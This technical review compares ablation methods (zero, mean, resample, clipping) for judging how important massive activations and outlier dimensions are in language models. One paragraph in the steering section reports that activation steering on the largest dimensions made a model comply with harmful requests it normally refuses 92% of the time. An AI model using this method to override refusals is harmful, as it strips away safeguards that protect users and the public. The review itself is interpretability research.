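Setting the massive activations to zero makes both models score slightly below the 40% or so expected from guessing. In LLaMA2-13B, this takes zeroing just two numbers in one hidden state. As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, and performance did not drop.

Setting the massive activations to their means does not noticeably change either model, and no perplexity rises by more than 0.02. The edit can still be large in absolute terms. In LLaMA2-7B's largest activation, mean ablation removes variation about 700 times the size of the median activation. Means computed from one collection of text also work on three others, so the values barely depend on the kind of text.

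Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as important biases, meaning constants that a model adds to its computation whatever the input. Owen and colleagues later repeated both interventions on a wider range of models.

The experiment tried only zero and the mean, so it doesn't show how large the values have to be. The model might work equally well with massive activations at half their usual size. To find out whether the size itself matters, researchers would have to try values in between.

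### Two senses of importance

The two results differ because the two ablations measure different kinds of importance. Zero ablation tests whether the model needs the value to be present, and these models clearly do. Mean ablation tests whether the model uses the value's variation from text to text, and these models make almost no use of it.

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, draw a similar line between a "substrate", which the computation needs in order to run, and "content", which tells later layers something about the task. They test whole attention and feed-forward blocks. For each block they either zero its output at one token or swap in its output from another, broadly similar prompt. They score the swap as

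$$S_{\text{swap}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $Y$ is the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, and they score zeroing in the same way. If the swap scores higher, wrong information does more harm than no information, and the block mainly carries content. If zeroing scores higher, the block behaves as a substrate.

The first feed-forward block of GPT-2 small carries content when the model recalls facts. Replacing the block's output with its output from another prompt scored 0.181, about 2.3 times as much as zeroing it. When a prompt about who owns Yahoo! Tech was given the output from a prompt about a carnival in Cologne, the correct answer fell from first place to 95th. The block ranked first of 24 under this swap but ninth under zeroing. When the model instead had to work out which of two people received something,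 the same block behaved as a substrate.

Massive activations should show the substrate pattern strongly. Replacing one with the value from another text's starting token would usually change the activation by only a few percent, and the mean-ablation result suggests that this would barely affect the model.

### Which average to use

"Mean ablation" can refer to quite different replacements, depending on which values are averaged. If a dimension has a single massive activation of 2,557 in a 4,096-token text and is near zero at every other token, its mean over the text is about 0.6. Replacing the massive activation with 0.6 is almost the same as zeroing it, and would presumably break the model just as badly.

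Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging each massive activation separately. Owen and colleagues keep one set of averages for starting tokens and another for the rest. But many studies of other components average over all positions. For instance, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of attention heads in GPT-2 small, averages over every token in its 96 calibration prompts.

Resampling has the same ambiguity. A value taken from the starting token of another text would be close to the original, while a value from a random position would almost always be tiny. So two studies could report a "resample ablation" of the same massive activation, with one finding no effect and the other a collapse in model performance.

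### The objection that zero is an abnormal value

Zero is an ordinary value for most activations. The median-sized activation that Sun and colleagues tracked in LLaMA2-7B averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so zero is less than one standard deviation from its average. For the largest activation in the same model, zero is about 18 standard deviations from the average. In LLaMA2-13B, where the largest activation averages −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, the distance is about 87. Later layers have essentially never received a starting token with this activation at zero. The model's collapse when the activation is zeroed could therefore reflect the unfamiliar input more than the loss of anything the model was using.

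Li and Janson make this objection precise by separating two kinds of damage. "Deletion" is the loss of information that the original value carried about the text. "Spoofing" is the harm the replacement itself does, either by making the model treat the text as a different one or by creating a combination of values that never occurred in training. They argue that importance should measure only deletion. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete all of that information, so any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must be spoofing.

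In GPT-2 small, spoofing accounted for most of the effect of ablation. Li and Janson ablated each attention head and feed-forward block on the task of identifying who received something. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The ablation method also changed which components looked important. Rankings from counterfactual ablation, which keeps spoofing low, had a correlation of 0.907 with those from optimal ablation and 0.590 with those from zero ablation.

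Mean ablation of the massive activations in LLaMA2-13B does almost no damage, and optimal ablation can't do more than mean ablation when both use the same measure of damage. By Li and Janson's standard, these activations therefore have an importance close to zero, and nearly all the damage from zeroing them is spoofing. The result is slightly less clear-cut for LLaMA2-7B, because two of its massive activations are at the first period or line break. Replacing them with their means requires using that token's position, which is a small piece of information about the text.

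The zero-ablation result is still correct. An engineer who plans to compress LLaMA2-7B needs to know that setting four values to zero will ruin the model, whatever the reason. The result is misleading only if it is taken as evidence that those values carry information. *Thinking Sparks!* similarly treats a large effect from zero-ablating attention heads only as evidence that the model cannot do without the heads when they are removed completely.

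Replacing an activation with a value that occurs in practice, instead of zero, does not guarantee a normal input either, because the value may not fit with the others around it. Guo and colleagues check for this with their swap score, which cannot exceed 1 under ideal conditions. For GPT-2 small's first feed-forward block, the score exceeded 1 on a task of continuing a repeated pattern. In one example, the swap moved the correct word from first place to 3,408th and filled the top places with words from the other prompt. Guo and colleagues exclude such cases from their interpretation.

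Replacing activations with zero can also make a result look better than it should. *Through the Looking Glass* kept only the components it had identified as necessary for a prediction and replaced all the others. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero, but in 3% when it came from another input. Some of the other components had been making the predicted word less likely, and zeroing them removed that effect.

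### How far zero and mean ablation agree

For activations that aren't massive, zero and mean ablation often give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between runs.

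Zero and mean ablation gave the most similar results in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models on 67 points of English grammar. For each point, the researchers selected the 1% of hidden-state dimensions, across all layers, whose magnitudes differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated those dimensions and measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence. The drops in this rate under zero and mean ablation had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2.

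These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a single mean, averaged over all dimensions and layers, instead of a separate mean for each dimension. In the five models with near-perfect agreement, that mean was between about 0.00001 and 0.0001 in magnitude, so they were in effect comparing zero ablation with itself. In GPT-2, the mean was often clearly different from zero, and there the two methods diverged. Replacing a massive activation with this kind of mean would again amount to setting it to zero.

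Switching from zero to the single mean also affected the control, which used randomly chosen dimensions. Zeroing lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 percentage points for the selected dimensions and 1.68 for the random ones. Using the single mean lowered it by 7.88 and 5.82 points, so the gap shrank from about six points to two. Since the replacement hardly changed in five of the models, most of the extra loss in accuracy probably came from Gemma and GPT-2.

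In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found that most of the values attention heads produce just before the mixing step center on zero, which is a simple reason why zero and mean ablation sometimes have similar effects. With a random half of these values ablated, Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.05% to 48.03% under zero ablation and 49.71% under mean ablation. Setting each one to its most common value left accuracy slightly higher, at 51.30%. Replacing them with values from random inputs, such as strings of random characters, reduced accuracy to between 18% and 27%.

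Replacement methods that cause similar damage on average can still rank components differently. *Conditional Co-Ablation* looked for backup heads, which take over when other heads stop working, and tested how well the damage from removing each head alone could identify them. Ranking heads by this damage scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

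Activation statistics can often predict whether the choice between zero and the mean will matter. The two replacements differ by the mean, $\mu$, so the ratio of $|\mu|$ to the activation's standard deviation shows how unusual zero would be. For the median-sized activation in LLaMA2-7B, the ratio is about 0.7, and the two ablations should give nearly the same result. For the largest massive activations in the two LLaMA2 models, it is about 18 and 87. The mean and standard deviation have to come from the same position and dimension across many texts, for the reason given above.

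### Controls for the number of values removed

Almost any removal may do some damage, so an ablation needs a comparison. The simplest is to remove equally many ordinary values, as Sun and colleagues did. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also matches the kind of component. For a target set with a given number of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, it draws a random set with the same numbers of each and computes

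$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without control} - \text{accuracy without target}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}$$

A positive score means that removing the target hurts more than removing an equally large random set.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compares ablating five target heads with ablating 1,000 random sets of heads and another 1,000 matched to the target by layer, because a single random set might be unusually harmless. It chooses the target heads on one part of the data and measures their effect on another, since heads that look important partly by luck should look less important on new data. It measures damage by the log-probability of the right answer, because accuracy can hide changes when a model is already near its lowest or highest possible score. The five heads passed both comparisons, with at most about one control set in a thousand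 doing as much damage.

### Controls for the amount removed

Zeroing the same number of values is not a fair comparison when the values differ in size. Zeroing an activation of 2,600 changes the hidden state 13,000 times as much as zeroing one of 0.2. If the first edit does more damage, the activation may have a special role, or the edit may just be bigger. A norm-matched control accounts for size by removing a different vector with the same norm, or length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

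In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) tested whether features that stay active over many tokens make hidden states at different positions resemble each other. They took the features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large set. In Gemma 2 9B on WikiText, removing a persistent feature lowered their measure of resemblance by 3.0%, while removing a feature that was active at first but did not persist left it unchanged to within rounding.

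They also checked how much each ablation removed. Where both features were active, the persistent feature accounted for a median of 1.2% of the hidden state's squared norm and the control for 0.29%. Ablating the persistent feature therefore removed about four times as much squared norm, or twice as much length, and it removed more than ablating the control in 80% of cases. Because persistence and size varied together, the comparison did not separate their effects.

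Size alone may not explain the whole difference. If the effect were proportional to squared norm, the control should have lowered resemblance by about 0.75%, which would not round to zero. But the control feature was not active throughout, so the imbalance over the full stretch of text was probably more than fourfold. The experiment also measured a property of the hidden states, not the model's predictions, so it illustrates the confound but does not measure causal importance in the sense used here.

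Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a norm-matched control in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They looked for features active both when a model answers a question directly and when it reasons in writing first. Removing these shared features lowered the probability of the model's direct answer. Removing other features of matched norm left it almost unchanged, so the length of the removed vector could not explain the effect. Removing either of two random sets with the same number of features also left it almost unchanged. Removing the same number of features with the largest activations lowered the probability only slightly more than removing the shared ones.

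Zeroing ordinary values cannot provide a norm-matched control for a massive activation. If a token has one activation of 2,600 and 4,095 others around 0.2, the large one accounts for more than 99.99% of the squared norm, so zeroing all the others would not come close to matching it. Matching it with values from other tokens would mean zeroing every activation at about 41,000 ordinary tokens, ten times as many as a 4,096-token text contains.

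The mean-ablation result partly fills this gap. Replacing LLaMA2-7B's largest activation with its mean typically changes it by about 141, more than ten times the length of an ordinary token's entire hidden state, but does no harm. A large absolute change is therefore not enough to cause damage. However, the change is only about 5% relative to the token's own hidden state, whereas zeroing the activation removes nearly all of that state.

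A closer control would set the massive activation to zero and write the same value into another dimension of the same token. This would keep the length of the hidden state the same and change only the location of the large value. If the model still collapsed, the particular dimension would have to matter, not only the length of the hidden state.

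## Comparing large and ordinary activations within one model

Removing a model's outlier dimensions usually harms its performance far more than removing the same number of ordinary ones. But most of the experiments that found this compare only the two groups, so they don't show whether a larger outlier matters more than a smaller one.

### Outlier dimensions in BERT

The earliest of these experiments used BERT, which predicts missing words in a passage instead of the next word. BERT normalizes after each block, so its hidden state is a normalized vector. The last step of each layer multiplies every dimension by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. Setting a dimension's scaling factor and bias to zero in every layer removes that dimension from all the hidden states the layers produce.

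In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched for dimensions whose scaling factor and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. Two of the 768 dimensions in BERT-base qualified, 308 and 381. The search used parameter size, but activations in these dimensions were also abnormally high for up to 95% of tokens.

Removing both outlier dimensions raised BERT-base's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) from 2.30 to 4.53, which means perplexity rose from about 10 to 93. Removing two random dimensions raised the loss to only 2.31, averaged over 1,000 draws. In RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, removing the outliers raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while removing random dimensions raised it to 2.00.

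Kovaleva and colleagues also tested whether size alone explained the damage. They sorted BERT-base's scaling factors by size across all layers, zeroed the largest ones along with their biases, and then repeated the test starting from the largest biases.

| Parameters set to zero | Loss with 12 pairs removed | Loss with 24 pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 2.31 | 2.32 |
| Pairs with the largest scaling factors | 2.72 | 2.74 |
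| Pairs with the largest biases | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Dimension 381 in every layer | 2.44 | |
| Dimension 308 in every layer | 3.32 | |
| Both dimensions in every layer | | 4.53 |

Removing the largest parameters did more damage than removing random ones, but removing the two outlier dimensions throughout the model did the most. The comparison is somewhat biased against size as a predictor of damage, because removing the largest parameters can leave a dimension intact in some layers, and those layers may restore part of what the others lost.

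Which of the two outliers mattered more also depended on the task. After training BERT further on each task, Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing dimension 308 lowered the score by 23.4 points on a test of sentence similarity and by 2.2 on a test of grammatical acceptability. Removing dimension 381 lowered the same scores by 4.4 and 22.2 points, so no single ranking of the two dimensions by size could match their importance on both tasks.

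When the researchers removed both dimensions before the extra training, BERT lost at most 2.9 points on any task. A model trained with these dimensions depends on them, but BERT can learn the same tasks almost as well without them.

The study reports similar effects in GPT-2, BART, ELECTRA and XLNet. But in those models, the dimensions were found by removing them one at a time and selecting those whose removal did the most damage, so the results don't test whether activation size predicts which dimensions those are.

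### When the definition includes the damage

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment with five separately fine-tuned copies. They measured accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The intact model scored 84.5%. Accuracy fell to 81.4% without dimension 308, 73.2% without 381 and 58.4% without both. Removing one or two random dimensions left it at 84.5%.

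Puccetti and colleagues also changed the definition of an outlier dimension. It now had to have large parameters across the layers, and disabling it had to do at least five times as much damage on a representative task as disabling other dimensions. Outliers under this definition matter more than ordinary dimensions by construction, so the gap between them isn't evidence that size predicts importance. The second condition was added because disabling some dimensions with large parameters did no special damage, which also counts against treating size as a measure of importance.

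A BERT model trained from a different random start had two candidate outliers. From 80,000 training steps onward, removing dimension 218 clearly lowered accuracy, but removing dimension 674 alone did not. In a Vision Transformer, which classifies images, removing one candidate lowered accuracy on a 100-category test from 92.5% to 92.3%, and removing another lowered it to 90.5%. Removing both lowered it to 84.9%, so tests of single dimensions can miss damage that appears only when several are removed together.

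The relationship between size and damage also varied by layer. Puccetti and colleagues report that damage for dimension 381 in BERT-base was greatest in the layers where its activations were large and closely tied to the input word's frequency. They report the reverse for dimension 308, with the greatest damage in the final layers. RoBERTa had one outlier dimension of each kind.

### Removing up to seven dimensions from larger models

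Dettmers and colleagues tested next-token prediction models with up to 13 billion parameters. Each model had at most seven outlier dimensions. They set these dimensions to zero and took two measurements.

The first measurement was inside the attention blocks, where each token divides its attention among the tokens available to it. Zeroing the outlier dimensions reduced the largest share from an average of about 40% to about 20%. For this measurement, Dettmers and colleagues tested each layer separately, passing the normal attention values forward so that errors could not build up. These percentages, labelled "top-1 softmax probability", describe attention, not the probability the model gives to its predicted word.

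For the second measurement, they let the change carry through the whole model, and perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model starts at a perplexity of 13.3, so an increase of that size would raise it to between about 93 and 146. Removing seven random dimensions instead raised perplexity by about 0.1% and lowered the largest attention share by at most 0.3%.

This is strong evidence that the outliers matter more as a group, at least when they are replaced with zero. However, the control matches the number of dimensions but not the amount removed. Zeroing an outlier 20 times as large as an ordinary value removes 400 times as much squared length.

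Zero is also an unusual value for these dimensions, most of which are always positive or always negative. The six typical values that Dettmers gives for an outlier dimension average about −46, with a standard deviation of about 16, so zero is roughly three standard deviations away, compared with 18 for the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B. Outlier dimensions therefore vary much more between tokens, relative to their average, and this variation may carry information.

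Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task Specific Knowledge*, found that a single outlier dimension in a fine-tuned model could be enough to perform the task with little error. The value of such a dimension must change with the input, because a nearly constant value could not distinguish one answer from another.

### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

Macocco and colleagues studied the last layer, where an activation's effect on the output is easiest to trace. They identified the outlier dimensions with the rank-based rule described earlier, using 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. For each passage, the model predicted the first token of the next word. The researchers then set either the outlier dimensions or all the other dimensions to zero.

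| Model | Outlier dimensions | Average distance from mean, in standard deviations | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without outliers | Accuracy with only outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 9.8 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 9.6 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 11.9 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 10.8 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 8.8 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
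| OPT-13B | 4 | 29.1 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 17.2 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 9.2 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

(The paper's text gives 36 as the highest count of outlier dimensions, but its table lists 38 for Qwen.)

Removing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%, so the outliers mattered far more than ordinary dimensions in six of the eight models. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, removing the outliers lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, although these two models had the most extreme outliers. They also had the fewest outliers, so fewer dimensions were removed, but removing only 12 from Llama-3-8B lowered its accuracy by 7.4 points.

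In most of the models, last-layer outliers push the prediction toward common words. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B, the model predicted just 195 different tokens across the 50,000 texts, and it predicted "the" 15,272 times. Keeping 36 random dimensions instead gave about 7,250 different tokens, close to the intact model's 7,504. Removing the outliers raised the number to 11,116, as the model predicted rarer words.

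The words "the" and "a" make up 7.5% of the correct answers, so a model can get some right by guessing common words. This may explain why Pythia-12B reached 4.7% accuracy using only its outlier dimensions, compared with less than 0.1% using random dimensions.

The last layer makes the mechanism simple to write down. A model scores each token $t$ by multiplying the last-layer activations $h_j$ by that token's weights $W_{t,j}$ in the final matrix and adding up the results. The sum splits into two parts:

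$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{j \in \text{outliers}} W_{t,j}\,h_j + \sum_{j \notin \text{outliers}} W_{t,j}\,h_j$$

Pythia-12B has 36 outlier dimensions that raise the scores of certain common words. When the model predicted one of these words, the outliers contributed about as much to its score as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. The outliers also raised the scores of common words when those words were wrong. When the model chose "States", correctly or not, they still added about 5 to the score of "the". The model chose "States" because the other dimensions raised the score of "States" even more.

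Macocco and colleagues compare the outliers to a constant term that favors common words, which the rest of the model must counteract when the context requires a different word. If this comparison is right, replacing the outliers with their averages would preserve most of the bias toward common words, and would probably do much less damage than setting them to zero.

**Large values with little effect.** In the same equation, an activation affects a token's score only through its product with a weight, and products with opposite signs cancel. OPT-13B's huge outliers can therefore have little effect. The contributions of its four outliers to the token they seemed to favor added up to almost nothing, and Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern. Removing StableLM-12B's outliers lowered its accuracy by 19.2 points, but the model then predicted fewer different tokens (1,821 instead of 8,029), so its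 outliers apparently have a different function.

**Outliers before they matter.** Saved versions of Pythia-12B from different points in training separate size from importance within a single model.

| Training step | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 3,000 | 22 | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| 4,000 | 38 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
| 16,000 | 22 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
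| 64,000 | 21 | 41.1% | 35.7% |

At step 4,000 the model had more outlier dimensions than at any other step in the table, but removing them reduced performance by only 0.4 points. At step 64,000 it had about half as many, and removing them reduced performance by 5.4 points. Counting the outliers at step 4,000 would therefore have badly overstated their importance. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the model first learned to predict common words by other means and later came to rely on the outliers for this, which freed the other dimensions to respond to context.

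### The opposite result in BERT

By contrast, BERT predicted common words more often and rare words less often without its outliers. Puccetti and colleagues tested this by having it fill in hidden words in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences. RoBERTa's predictions changed in much the same way.

Macocco and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the difference. BERT predicts masked words from the words on both sides, while the models they studied predict the next word, and the two studies define outliers differently. Where the edit is made may also matter. Puccetti and colleagues removed the dimensions in every layer, which disrupts most of the computation, and a badly damaged model might default to predicting common words. The last-layer edit leaves the earlier computation intact and removes only the dimensions' direct effect on the output.

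Word frequency seems to be involved in both cases. To test this, Puccetti and colleagues trained small BERT models on text with altered token frequencies. One model, trained on natural sentences with few separator tokens, fell from 79.2% to 47.4% on MNLI when they removed its worst outlier. Another, trained on text in which they had replaced many common tokens with rare ones, fell only from 76.8% to 74.4%. Changing the text also made the second model slightly worse overall, which could explain some of the difference.

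### Selecting dimensions by size

*Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) makes the best recent case for using size. It compares a ranking of dimensions by size with the effect of removing each dimension in turn, which is a more thorough control than removing a few random sets of dimensions.

Their tests used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They took 100 questions from each subject, measured activation sizes on 50 and tested accuracy on the other 50. For the direct test, they set one dimension to zero in every layer, recorded the accuracy, and repeated this for each dimension. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, that takes about 6.6 million answers. The size score needs only the activations from the first 50 questions:

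$$s_j = \frac{1}{LN}\sum_{l,\,n}\big|\bar h_{l,n,j}\big|$$

Here $\bar h_{l,n,j}$ is the average of dimension $j$ over the tokens of question $n$ at layer $l$. The score is the mean absolute value of these averages over all $N$ questions and $L$ layers. A dimension that is consistently positive or consistently negative scores high, while one that swings between large positive and negative values may score low.

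For each subject, Roh and colleagues shortlisted the 100 dimensions with the highest scores. On average, the shortlist included 89.4% of the ten most damaging dimensions, while 100 random dimensions from Gemma-2-2B would include about 4%. The shortlist included 94.9% of the five most damaging dimensions and 78.9% of the 20 most damaging.

Size is therefore a good way to find most of the important dimensions with little computation. But it is a poor way to judge any one dimension on the list, because at least 90 of the 100 are outside the top ten. Many of the 100 are barely outliers. In high school biology, the highest score was 115.2 and the hundredth was 1.9, while the average over all dimensions was 1.2.

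The list of most damaging dimensions is noisy. With 50 questions, one changed answer moves accuracy by two points, and the tenth most damaging dimension in Gemma-2-2B lowered accuracy by only 4.1 points on average. One or two answers could therefore change which dimensions are in the top ten. This noise should reduce the measured overlap, so size may predict which dimensions are truly important somewhat better than the measured 89.4%.

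Roh and colleagues also checked whether the selected dimensions were specific to a subject. As a control, they removed a dimension with the same rank in another subject, chosen at random. At rank 5, removing the subject's own dimension led to a loss of 3.4 points, compared with 1.9 for the other subject's dimension. At rank 20, the losses were 1.1 and 0.2 points. The control dimensions are large in another subject but may be smaller in the one tested, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of subject matter.

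The removals also don't separate the effects of outlier dimensions from those of massive activations. Dimension 334, the highest-scoring in Gemma-2-2B, had a value of about 2,044 at the BOS token and values between about 115 and 150 at many words related to the topic. Setting the whole dimension to zero removes both the BOS value and the smaller ones, and either could have caused the damage.

### Steering with the largest dimensions

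Removing a dimension shows whether a model needs it. Roh and colleagues also tested whether changing the large dimensions could improve the model. They averaged the hidden states for questions the model answered correctly, subtracted the average for questions it got wrong, and added the difference to the hidden state on new questions:

$$\tilde h_l = h_l + \alpha\,(m \odot v_l)$$

Here $v_l$ is the difference at layer $l$, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that limits the change to the chosen dimensions.

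Changing only the large dimensions raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy by an average of 3.09 points, while changing all dimensions raised it by 1.51. Changing only the large ones did better in 34 subjects and worse in five. It also gave larger average gains in OLMo-2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

Part of the advantage came from tuning. Roh and colleagues report the best result over all settings they tried, and the restricted method has one more setting to tune, the number of dimensions to change. With that number fixed at 100 for every subject, the gain was 1.47 points, slightly below the gain from changing all dimensions. The gain rose to 2.07 points with 500 dimensions, more than a fifth of the total. The exam experiment also had no comparison with random dimensions, so it can't show that choosing dimensions by size works better than choosing them at random.

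In a second experiment, which included that comparison, researchers tried to make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Changing the selected dimensions, 13% of the total, succeeded 92% of the time. Changing all dimensions succeeded 84% of the time, and changing an equal number of random ones succeeded less than 60% of the time. At a given strength, the random version probably made a smaller change, since differences between averages tend to be larger in dimensions with larger values. But the researchers tried a range of strengths, and changing random dimensions never worked as well as changing the selected ones. This supports choosing dimensions by size over choosing them at random, though it again compares one group of dimensions with another.

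### A large gap between groups can hide a poor ranking

In this invented example, a researcher removes four outlier dimensions and four ordinary ones from a model, one at a time, and records the loss in accuracy.

| Dimension | Size | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 5 |
| B | 600 | 8 |
| C | 300 | 9 |
| D | 150 | 6 |
| E | 3 | 0.2 |
| F | 2 | 0.1 |
| G | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| H | 1 | 0.3 |

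The outliers cause 7 points of damage on average, 28 times the 0.25 points caused by the ordinary dimensions. The rank correlation between size and damage is 0.64 across all eight dimensions, but this reflects the difference between the two groups. Within each group the correlation is negative. It is −0.4 among the four outliers, where the largest does the least damage, and −0.6 among the ordinary dimensions.

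The covariance of size $S$ and damage $D$ splits into a part between the groups $G$ and a part within them:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,D) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid G],\, \mathbb{E}[D \mid G]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(S,D \mid G)\big]$$

In the example, the first part is about 820 and the second about −94. Because outliers are much larger than the other dimensions, the difference between the two groups can dominate a correlation over all dimensions. Testing whether larger outliers are also more important requires calculating the correlation among the outliers alone.

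### Damage by size rank

Dettmers et al. and Macocco et al. each removed all of a model's outlier dimensions together, and Sun et al. did the same with the massive activations in LLaMA2. None of these experiments gives separate results for larger and smaller outliers. Roh et al. come closest by removing dimensions individually and reporting the average loss at several ranks.

| Rank | Gemma-2-2B, ranked by size | Gemma-2-2B, ranked by damage | Qwen3-8B, ranked by size | Qwen3-8B, ranked by damage |
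|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.40 | 14.56 | 37.55 | 51.33 |
| 2 | 5.23 | 9.72 | 49.91 | 34.63 |
| 5 | 3.37 | 5.82 | 0.18 | 9.86 |
| 10 | 3.37 | 4.14 | 1.09 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 2.28 | 0.73 | 1.33 |

(Losses are in percentage points. A second table in the paper gives the 5.23 for Gemma at rank 3 instead of rank 2.)

In Gemma-2-2B, larger dimensions tended to matter more. Intervening on the largest caused a loss of 11.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the hundredth-largest, although the fifth and tenth caused equal losses. In Qwen3-8B, the second-largest dimension caused a greater loss than the largest, and the fifth caused almost none, less than the hundredth. The model's two largest dimensions were both very important, but size was not a useful guide to how the rest ranked.

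The columns ranked by damage overstate the losses. For each subject, they show the worst of thousands of results, chosen on the same 50 questions used to measure the loss, and some of those results will be bad partly by chance. The columns ranked by size avoid this problem because their ranking comes from separate questions.

These figures are averages over 57 subjects for five ranks in two models, and a given rank can refer to different dimensions in different subjects. They show damage by rank rather than by size. None of the studies discussed here plots the damage from individual outliers against their sizes, so the shape of that relationship remains unknown for these models.

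### Clipping at several thresholds

Clipping is another graded test, since it limits large values without removing them completely. Zani applied it to RecurrentGemma-2B in a bachelor's thesis, *Exploring the Behavior of Outlier Channels in Hybrid-LLM Architectures*. This model combines attention with recurrent blocks, which carry a running summary of the text from token to token.

Zani measured activations at 26 kinds of location in each layer. A channel, meaning a dimension at one of these locations, counted as an outlier if its average was far enough from the average of all channels there. At a threshold of six standard deviations, 2,464 of about 1.5 million channels qualified. Zani then limited each outlier channel to a range around its own mean:

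$$\mu_c - k\sigma_c \;\leq\; x \;\leq\; \mu_c + k\sigma_c$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and a smaller $k$ means tighter clipping.

| Limit ($k$) | Grade-school science (ARC-Easy) | Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Math problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 71.9% | 70.9% | 30.9% | 5.6% |
| 6 | 71.0% | 69.6% | 30.1% | 5.2% |
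| 5 | 71.3% | 69.3% | 29.2% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 69.7% | 27.3% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 67.3% | 68.1% | 19.2% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 48.3% | 43.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |

Tighter clipping reduced accuracy more, but the threshold at which accuracy began to fall depended on the task. At $k = 4$, accuracy was unchanged on the science questions but had fallen by 3.6 points on trivia. At $k = 2$, the model could answer almost no trivia questions. The method has separate settings for choosing channels and for clipping them, but the results list only one threshold per run. A lower threshold may therefore have clipped more channels as well as clipping each one harder.

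The curve also reflects how far a channel's values move from their mean, rather than how large they are. A channel that stays between 490 and 510, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 5, would pass through the tightest limit unchanged, however large it is compared with other channels. A channel near zero except for a value of 2,600 at one token in 4,096 has a standard deviation of about 41, so if it qualified for clipping, even the loosest limit would cut that value to about 245. Zani's results show that the model depends on these channels being able to move away from their usual values, but not whether those usual values need to be large.

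## Comparing models with larger and smaller outliers

Some models lose all ability to predict text when researchers set their massive activations to zero, while others predict it as well as before. The activations' absolute size does not explain this difference. Their size relative to the median explains it better, but too few models allow this comparison to settle the question.

### The same edit in 18 models

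Owen and colleagues ran the widest test, searching 18 models for massive activations using the usual rule. They found them in all but OLMo-2-7B. In each of the other 17, they repeated the LLaMA2 experiment, zeroing the massive activations once, where they first appear, and measuring perplexity on the same three collections of text.

The table shows their results on WikiText with the BOS token in place. The last column is the perplexity after the edit divided by the perplexity before it.

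| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 5,000,000 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 2,540 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 2,180 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 1,750 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 689 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 | 25 |
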